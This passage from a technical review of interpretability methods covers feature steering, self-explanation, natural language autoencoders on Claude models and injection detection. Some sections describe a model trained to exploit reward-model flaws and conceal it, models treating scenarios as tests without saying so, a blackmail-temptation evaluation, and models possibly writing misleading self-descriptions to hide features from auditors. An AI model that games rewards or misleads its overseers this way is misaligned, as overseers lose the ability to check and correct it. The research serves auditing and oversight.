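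They attribute most of these excesses to training that rewards ever larger effects. In one small model, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Changing only the training objective, to target the natural effect, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Interventions in the residual stream can also mislead, since these experiments were done there and some trained directions had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

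SAE features should be less prone to this, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, not a large effect on the output. But raising the steering strength until the output visibly changes brings back some of the problem. Paulo et al. and Gur-Arieh et al. both do this by searching for a multiplier that reaches a target divergence.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the label

An SAE has more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. If two feature vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 50 units of one also adds 15 units along the other. Later layers may respond to both features.

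Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured such side effects for 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet. For all 29, accuracy on a general knowledge test held up at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Moving a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering with a "pro-life" feature over the same range increased anti-abortion answers by 50% and anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for concerns about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. An explainer that saw only the answers about immigration would wrongly pick the "pro-life" feature as the one about immigration.

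These results occurred at steering strengths where the model still worked normally, so fluent and competent output doesn't rule out side effects. But the side effects may not all be faults of steering. In a preliminary test, Anthropic found that changing the prompt had similarly broad effects. Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in human writing, so the model may be reproducing a real association. The feature labels came from an automatic method and may be wrong. The measurements are also noisy, with ten samples per multiple-choice question.

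Later studies found side effects elsewhere. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering one safety behaviour often changes others. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects of steering a feature from statistics that require no steering, using 300 features in each of four models. In GPT-2 small, steering features with closer neighbours tended to disturb more features in a later layer (a correlation of 0.47). In Llama 3.1 8B, features predicted to have few side effects disturbed about 26% fewer later-layer features, per unit of effect on the output, than those predicted to have many. No single statistic was the best predictor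 in every model.

Neighbours can also make a feature look more powerful than it is. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares how strongly different features must be steered to make a model refuse requests. Features in crowded regions need less steering, apparently because steering them also activates neighbours that promote refusal. The steered text then reflects the whole group, but the explainer attributes it to one feature.

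### The same output from different vectors, and different outputs from one

If two vectors produce the same text, we can't tell from the text which of them the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why this should be common. A small push changes the model's next-token scores by approximately αJv, where v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and J is the matrix of each score's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If J maps a vector n to zero, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have approximately the same effect even though they point in different directions.

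They tested this with vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the added vectors had length 1, and the original steering vectors could be much longer, so the addition may have barely changed their direction. In another test, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores. This could mean that very different vectors have the same effect, or that neither vector had much effect. The algebra is sound, but these experiments don't show how different two equivalent vectors can be in practice.

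The choice of vector does matter. In *Angular Steering* (2025), steering within a plane defined by two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models.

The opposite problem occurs when a feature's effect depends on the context. For each context, Duan compared the change in all next-token scores with the feature's average change. The typical cosine similarity was 0.80 to 0.88 in the tiny model Pythia-70M, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, and about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Unrelated changes in 256 contexts would give about 0.06, so the effects in the last two models are more consistent than chance, but a feature's effect in one context is still a poor guide to its effect in another.

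This might overstate the problem for explanations, which usually need stronger steering, because stronger steering might have a more consistent effect. Duan added each feature's vector at strength 1. In Llama, the resulting vector of score changes across roughly 128,000 tokens had a length of about 12.8. The typical change in each token's score was therefore 0.04, which is too small to notice in generated text.

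Even a moderately inconsistent feature can mislead someone who reads only a few samples. Suppose steering with a feature produces text about cooking in 70% of contexts and about chemistry in the other 30%. Three randomly chosen contexts would all produce cooking text 34% of the time (0.7³). With ten contexts, this falls to 3%.

The output can also change with steering strength while staying fluent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a Gemma 2 2B feature for disclaimers about being an AI. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Almost 89% of these answers were free of repeated phrases, so the output hadn't broken down as it did in Qwen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat the two styles as effects of a single direction. But SAE features don't take negative values on real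 text, so the "we" voice may be weak evidence of what the feature normally does. They also screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switches of this kind.

### Real features that appear to do nothing

Later layers can cancel the effect of an intervention, which makes an important feature look useless. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer at a time from a language model. Another attention layer often compensated by contributing more, and some later MLPs that normally reduce the leading token's score reduced it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, if removing a layer directly lowered a token's score by 2 points, the final score would fall by only 0.6.

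That experiment removed whole layers, whereas self-explanation usually amplifies a single feature. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a reason to expect compensation there too. It argues that compensation is already present in the intact model rather than triggered by damage. On the "Mary and John" task, all seven attention heads that followed its proposed law counteracted the component being changed. If such heads respond in proportion to a component's output, they should counteract it more strongly when it is amplified.

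Compensation of this kind might help explain why steering tends to weaken in larger models, which *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as "drowning out" the intervention. This is different from a model openly correcting itself while steering continues.

Other features in the same layer can also hide a feature's role. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they subtracted any one of them at a strength of 500, the model could still write recipes and explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three, it wrote a recipe in the right format but with meaningless codes in place of some of the contents, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

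A strict search found such codes in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 texts produced with random vectors that distorted the residual stream by a similar amount, and none of 360 texts produced by subtracting five other sets of three features. The result seems to depend on these three features in particular. But seven is a small number, and subtracting the philosophy feature alone at twice the strength also produced one such text in 90. An explainer that tested the three features separately would probably have concluded that they have nothing to do with recipes.

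### Checking an explanation

The checks below separate a feature's effect from many of these other causes. An example with an invented feature and invented numbers shows what they can catch. The feature is in layer 20 of a language model, and its activations reach up to 25 on real text.

A researcher steers the model with the feature at strength 40 and has it continue "On our holiday we" 100 times. Many of the continuations are about a family whose boat runs into a storm. An explainer could reasonably propose any of the seven explanations in the table below. A judge who doesn't know how the texts were produced counts how often each theme appears, and the researcher repeats the count under other conditions.

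1. **Zero vector.** Run the same prompt without steering.
2. **Random vectors.** Steer with 20 random vectors of the same length as the feature's vector at strength 40.
3. **Other features' vectors.** Steer with 20 other features from the same layer, again at the same length.
4. **Strengths.** Steer with the original feature at 10, 20, 40 and 80.
5. **Prompts.** Steer at strength 40 with nine other openings, on subjects unrelated to holidays.
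6. **Fresh inputs.** Without steering, measure the feature's activation on new passages that fit the label and on similar ones that don't.

| Proposed explanation | Share of the original steered texts | Check that exposes it | Result of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family travel | 88% | Zero vector | 91% |
| Repeated phrases | 30% | Random vectors | 28% |
| A sudden turn of events | 57% | Other features' vectors | 52% |
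| Injury and death | 33% | Strengths | 3% at 10, 4% at 20, 60% at 80 |
| The sea | 62% | Prompts | 5% |
| Bad weather | 71% | Fresh inputs | Active on 46 of 50 passages about storms, but only 4 of 50 about snow, fog or drought |
| Storms | 70% | None | Passes all six |

Family travel comes from the prompt, so it appears without any steering. Repeated phrases appear in only 2% of unsteered texts, so comparing against the zero vector alone would make them look like an effect of the feature. The random vectors show that adding any vector of this size causes them.

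A random vector could still be too weak a control, because it often changes the output less than a feature's vector of the same length. Another control worth running is a random vector scaled up until it shifts the next-token probabilities as much as the feature's vector does.

A sudden turn of events appears in 52% of texts steered with other features, but in only 10% of those steered with random vectors. A real feature often introduces a subject that the prompt doesn't lead to, and the model has to change the story to fit it in. Random vectors therefore can't replace other features as a control, as Ferrando and colleagues' use of both in the vision study also suggests.

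The share of steered texts about storms rises from 15% at strength 10 to 44% at 20 and 70% at 40, then falls to 35% at 80 as the writing becomes incoherent. Injury and death become common only at strengths above 25, the feature's highest activation on real text. Someone who tried only strength 80 would choose the wrong label for the feature.

With the nine other prompts, 66% of texts still mention storms, but almost none mention the sea. The sea came from the combination of a storm and a holiday. Adding more prompts is usually more useful than drawing more samples from one prompt, because texts with the same opening tend to resemble each other.

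The fresh inputs rule out the label "bad weather", which more steered text about storms could not do. They can also show that a label is too narrow. If the feature is active on 41 of 50 passages about things like "a storm of protest", the label should include figurative storms. The researcher then needs to test the new label on a different set of passages, since it was based on this one.

If a feature's vector seems to do nothing, the researcher can also test it along with related features, as in the Qwen example.

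Some false explanations would pass all six checks. For example, the label "storms" is too narrow if the feature also responds to earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, but it would pass unless someone tested passages about them. Several other features might also pass with the same label, so the result doesn't show that this is the model's only storm feature, or its main one.

Steering could also wrongly support the claim that the model uses this feature to write about storms. The feature might activate on real passages about storms without affecting the output, while steering it produces text about storms through a pathway that is normally dormant. To test the claim, the researcher can remove the feature's contribution while the model reads real passages about storms. Suppose the average probability the model assigns to the correct next word, when that word is about storms, falls only from 0.30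 to 0.28. Then either the feature matters little, or later layers make up for most of the loss.

Repeating the removal while holding the later layers' outputs at their original values can help separate these possibilities. If the probability now falls to 0.21, the feature was contributing directly and the later layers were compensating. But holding those outputs fixed also puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own, so this test can mislead too.

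## Whether self-generated explanations work for very capable models

Most of the experiments so far used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading commercial ones. A more capable model might be better at putting the meaning of a feature's vector into words. But its features might represent subtler things, and it might react to the intervention in ways that smaller models don't.

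### A larger explainer for the same features

Ferrando and colleagues varied only the size of the explainer. They kept Gemma 3's image encoder fixed and paired it with language models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so each language model described the same steered features. Synthetic activation and AUROC rose with each increase in size, and the other two scores also tended to rise.

A better language model therefore writes better labels from the same steered encoder. But this doesn't show that the gap between steering and example search narrows with model size, because only steering was tested across sizes, and a larger model probably writes better labels from photographs too. Even the 27B model's steering labels had a lower AUROC than its labels from example search. A larger model can also make errors that smaller ones avoid, as when only the 27B model described a bird in the blank,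 unsteered image.

A larger explainer also has to be able to read the vectors. Each Gemma language model learned to read the encoder's output during its original training. The 70B Llama explainer in Belinda Li's study had not learned to read its input vectors during its original training, and it did worse than the 8B one.

### Enlarging the subject and the explainer together

In self-explanation, the same model is both subject and explainer, so a larger subject also means a larger explainer. Pepper and colleagues tested self-explanation with four Qwen-2.5 models, from 7B to 72B. For each model, they trained one full-matrix adapter on topic vectors from the middle half of its layers. The model then described vectors for new topics, and a program ranked about 50,000 topics by their similarity to each description. A description counted as correct if the right topic was among the first 100, which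 would happen 0.2% of the time by chance.

Larger models also have more knowledge of the topics, which could improve their descriptions even if they are no better at reading vectors. To measure this effect, Pepper and colleagues prompted each model in ordinary text to describe every topic without using its name or obvious synonyms, and scored these descriptions in the same way. These scores give a rough ceiling for self-explanation. The ceiling stopped rising at an intermediate model size, while trained self-explanation kept improving up to 72B parameters and came closer to it. Better knowledge of the topics therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

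Untrained self-explanation stayed below 2% at every model size. This somewhat understates the method, because the experiment used only one intervention strength. Trying six strengths raised the untrained result from 0.9% to 17.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 3.1% on Qwen-2.5 7B. Size alone doesn't seem to fix the mismatch between middle-layer vectors and the token embeddings a model normally takes as input.

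Two things complicate the upward trend with training. The ceiling isn't strict, because a self-explanation may name the topic when the descriptions that set the ceiling don't. The adapter also gains parameters as the model's vectors get longer, so part of the improvement could come from a bigger adapter. The 14B and 32B models can be compared without this second problem, because their vectors are the same length and so their adapters are the same size. Averaged over layers, the 32B model did better. But at each model's best layer, the right topic came first for 32.3% of the 32B model's descriptions, compared with 39.9% for the 14B model. Pepper and colleagues point out that the 32B model's best layer comes unusually early, and suggest that its later layers mostly refine the output.

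The comparison on SAE features used Llama models of two sizes, with SAEs from Goodfire. The table shows generation scores, with six attempts per feature for each method.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, untrained | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Self-explanation, best adapter | 59.2% | 69.7% |
| Search label | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Search label plus paraphrases | 56.1% | 60.4% |

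The adapter leads the paraphrased labels by 3 points at 8B (where the preprint had a tie) and by 9 points at 70B. On detection at 70B, the better adapter had an F1 of 0.760, compared with 0.701 for the paraphrased labels. Untrained self-explanation gained about 12 points on generation.

The comparison uses two different SAEs with different labels, so it doesn't isolate model size. The subject model also writes the test passages for the generation score, and a larger model may follow a description more closely. However, the plain search labels scored about the same at both sizes, so the test didn't simply get easier. Larger models probably do explain their features better, at least with a trained adapter. Training an adapter for the 70B model took 9 to 15 hours on three GPUs, which is little compute for a company that already has labelled features.

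### Natural language autoencoders

The evidence from frontier models comes from a related method with a different target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied it to three of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains whole activations, not single features, and trained copies of the model do the explaining, not the model itself. It works as follows:

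1. Run the subject model on some text, take an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
2. Give it to the verbaliser, a trained copy of the subject model, in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the reconstructor. This is another trained copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It outputs a vector ĥ.
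4. Train both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because the error can't be backpropagated through sampled words. This training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

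Here h̄ is the average activation. As an invented example, if the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Using h̄ as every reconstruction would give an FVE of 0.

An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer vector as an embedding, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the break. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early runs without a warm start, the verbaliser sometimes began writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

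The method needs no labels for the activations, so it can find content that nobody thought to ask about. However, it takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Reading every token becomes impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

Comparing the three Claude models can't isolate the effect of model size, because their autoencoders had different training budgets. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations worst, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information, such as a user trait implied by the text.

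### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, the verbaliser's description already mentions a rabbit.

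They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and passed both versions through the reconstructor, R. The difference gives a steering vector, which they added at the line break only:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in a house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps partly because doing so introduces the full reconstruction error, much of which cancels out in Δ.

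The vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse", which appears in the edited text. A second edit avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. No number appears in the edit, so the description seems to have captured something that influences the model's choice. But the behaviour is fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

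### What the descriptions found in Claude models

Anthropic used the method while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only plausible cue. Across five transcripts, the descriptions rarely mentioned any foreign language except the one the model went on to use. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

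The team also looked for signs that the model treated a scenario as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested in its output. The share was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. It tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as expected if it reflects how often the model treats a scenario as a test. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed less than the model's own text did, because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

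Another test compared the autoencoder directly with SAE features. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An AI agent investigated this model with different sets of tools. With the autoencoder, it could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connects them.

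Some of this success may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge. It started as a copy of the altered model, which was trained on made-up documents about the flaws, and its descriptions sometimes named the fictional study that those documents discuss. The activation may have contained only "reward model flaw", with the verbaliser adding the rest from its training. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents.

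### Confabulated claims

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims about the input text against the text. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about the theme, 28% of claims that named an entity such as a person, and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

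Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team looks for repeated themes and distrusts details that appear only once. These measurements cover only claims about the input, which a judge can check against the text. A claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked this way, and nobody knows whether such claims are more or less reliable.

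### Why a good reconstruction can come from false sentences

The loss compares two vectors and doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. If the verbaliser described every text about dogs as being about baking, and vice versa, the reconstructor would learn the swap, and the loss would be as low as with true descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information doesn't depend on the exact wording. But the swap between dogs and baking would remain after a paraphrase or translation. The tests show that the reconstructor uses the meaning of the sentences, but it can use a false meaning just as well as a true one.

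Deleting a single true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, so training puts some pressure on the verbaliser to be accurate. But the effect was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description are false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

Later in 2026, researchers tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. One had a normal warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the descriptions from both autoencoders.

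| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up reconstructing almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. In the normal case, reinforcement learning improved the FVE but made the descriptions less truthful.

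This may be partly because the reconstructor gets most of its useful information from a small true part of each description. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary from text to text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in the example with dogs and baking.

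Training did remove content that was merely useless. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps, because a constant sentence carries no information about the activation. So reinforcement learning can remove irrelevant habits learned in the warm start, but it does little to correct false ones that help the reconstructor.

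Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own run on it. The descriptions of Opus 4.6 were much more truthful, even though their FVE was lower, at 0.61. This is only a hint that a more capable verbaliser may confabulate less, because the texts and judges also differed. For both models, the FVE is a poor guide to whether a description is true.

These results are limited evidence about explanations of single features, because the autoencoders learned only from whole activations. The experiments with Claude show that a copy of a frontier model can learn to turn its activations into useful text, but not that it describes single features accurately.

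### Models that detect an inserted vector

Some models can report that someone has added a vector to their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. The vectors represented known concepts, such as text in capital letters. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before their own output could have revealed it.

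The two most capable models in the study generally did best, but the trend across models was uneven and depended on how Anthropic had trained them. Only the models' detection and naming of the concept can count as accurate. When a model added that the thought felt "overly intense", it may have made this up.

Detection doesn't require a large model, at least in a simpler task. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) listed ten labelled tokens in a prompt and added a concept vector at one of them, or at none. The model had to answer with the altered token's label or "none". Only its first output token counted, so it couldn't use its own text as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

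| | Altered token identified | "None" when nothing was added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't reacting to just any disturbance. The 4B model did better than the 8B one, which is evidence against a simple link between accuracy and size. The figures aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate, and the models didn't have to name them.

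*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injections to a particular stage of training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, trained only to predict text, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The version trained as an assistant made no false reports and detected some real injections. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training to imitate good ones. Detection rates were higher in Qwen3-235B than in the much smaller Gemma, though this compares only two models, from different companies.

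A model can detect an injected vector without knowing what it means. At moderate strength, the Gemma assistant reported 10.8% of injections but both reported and correctly named only 4.6%. Detecting and naming rely on largely separate parts of the model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates reports that name the right concept from those that name a wrong one or none. It also finds that answers become less coherent as the injection gets stronger, as often happens with steering.

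*Latent Introspection* (2026) injects the concept while the model processes earlier text and stops before the model writes its answer. According to its title, models can detect these earlier injections too. Ending the intervention before the model writes may therefore not prevent it from reacting to the injection.

Detection could help explain features, since a model that correctly names an injected concept has in effect explained the vector. It could also contaminate steered text. If a model steered with a feature for aquariums starts to write about an intrusive thought, an explainer might label the feature "introspection". These experiments only measured whether models detect vectors, so it is conjecture that detection makes feature labels worse. Steering with other features from the same layer should reveal the problem, because remarks about intrusive thoughts would appear with many of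 them.

### Models that recover while steering continues

A model can also abandon the steered topic partway through its answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steers five models with features unrelated to the question and counts the answers in which the model openly starts again and improves. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 3.8% of answers. In one, it was steered with a feature for body positions while answering a question about probability. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well. Four smaller models, with 2B to 27B parameters, recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. The experiments don't show whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

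The model can restart without detecting the vector. When the researchers gave the unsteered 70B model the off-topic beginnings of steered answers, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a correction, and steering seems to make one less likely.

The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. The team compared three continuations under the same steering and scored their relevance to the question. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written by an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text helps the model stay on topic, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. The model's own correction may be a stronger cue than a generic passage, or internal mechanisms may counteract the steering. When the team switched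 off 26 features associated with self-correction, the model restarted about 25% less often, while switching off random features had no such effect.

Open recovery is too rare, at 3.8%, to spoil many explanations, and phrases like "wait, that's not right" make it easy to spot. Methods that use only the first 8 to 25 tokens of steered text, as Paulo and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, would probably miss most restarts anyway. Unannounced recovery, which the study didn't measure, would be a bigger problem because the text would look ordinary and the feature would seem to do little.

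The recovery rate also depends on the prompt. Instructing the 70B model to stop and return to the topic if it drifted raised successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Prompts used to explain features through steering should therefore not include instructions to stay on topic.

### Descriptions that mislead

A capable model might learn to describe its features in a way that hides what they do. Pepper and colleagues mention the risk that models learn to produce misleading self-descriptions, and Lindsey speculates that introspection could make deception more advanced, but neither tests the idea.

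Self-explanations could plausibly become unreliable if they were used in training. Suppose a company penalised a model whenever it described one of its features as about deception. Training could reduce the penalty by changing either the feature or the description. Changing the description may well be easier, and the company couldn't tell from the penalty alone which had changed.

Experiments have shown a milder version, in which training changes what a model reports about its activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction behind refusals from the Gemma assistant raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model could evidently have reported many more injections than it did. The paper hypothesizes that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, the model under-reported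 because of its training, without necessarily intending to deceive.

Evidence about trained explainers is mixed. The activation oracle built on a model that hides a secret word rarely revealed the word, but the autoencoder built on the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 revealed what that model had learned to conceal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder might report honestly even if its subject model would not, because the reward for reconstruction encourages the verbaliser to include everything in the activation.

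That incentive is weak for small components. If a feature accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out of the description lowers the FVE by about 0.01 at most, but the feature could still matter for safety. The team also worries that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can find it in the activations.

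A misleading label for a single feature would be easier to catch, because the feature's activation on new text doesn't depend on the model's description of it. If a model described a deception feature as a cooking feature, passages about cooking wouldn't activate it. Someone other than the subject model should write those passages, though. In Pepper and colleagues' version of the generation score, the subject model writes them, so a model that misdescribed its features could also influence the test.
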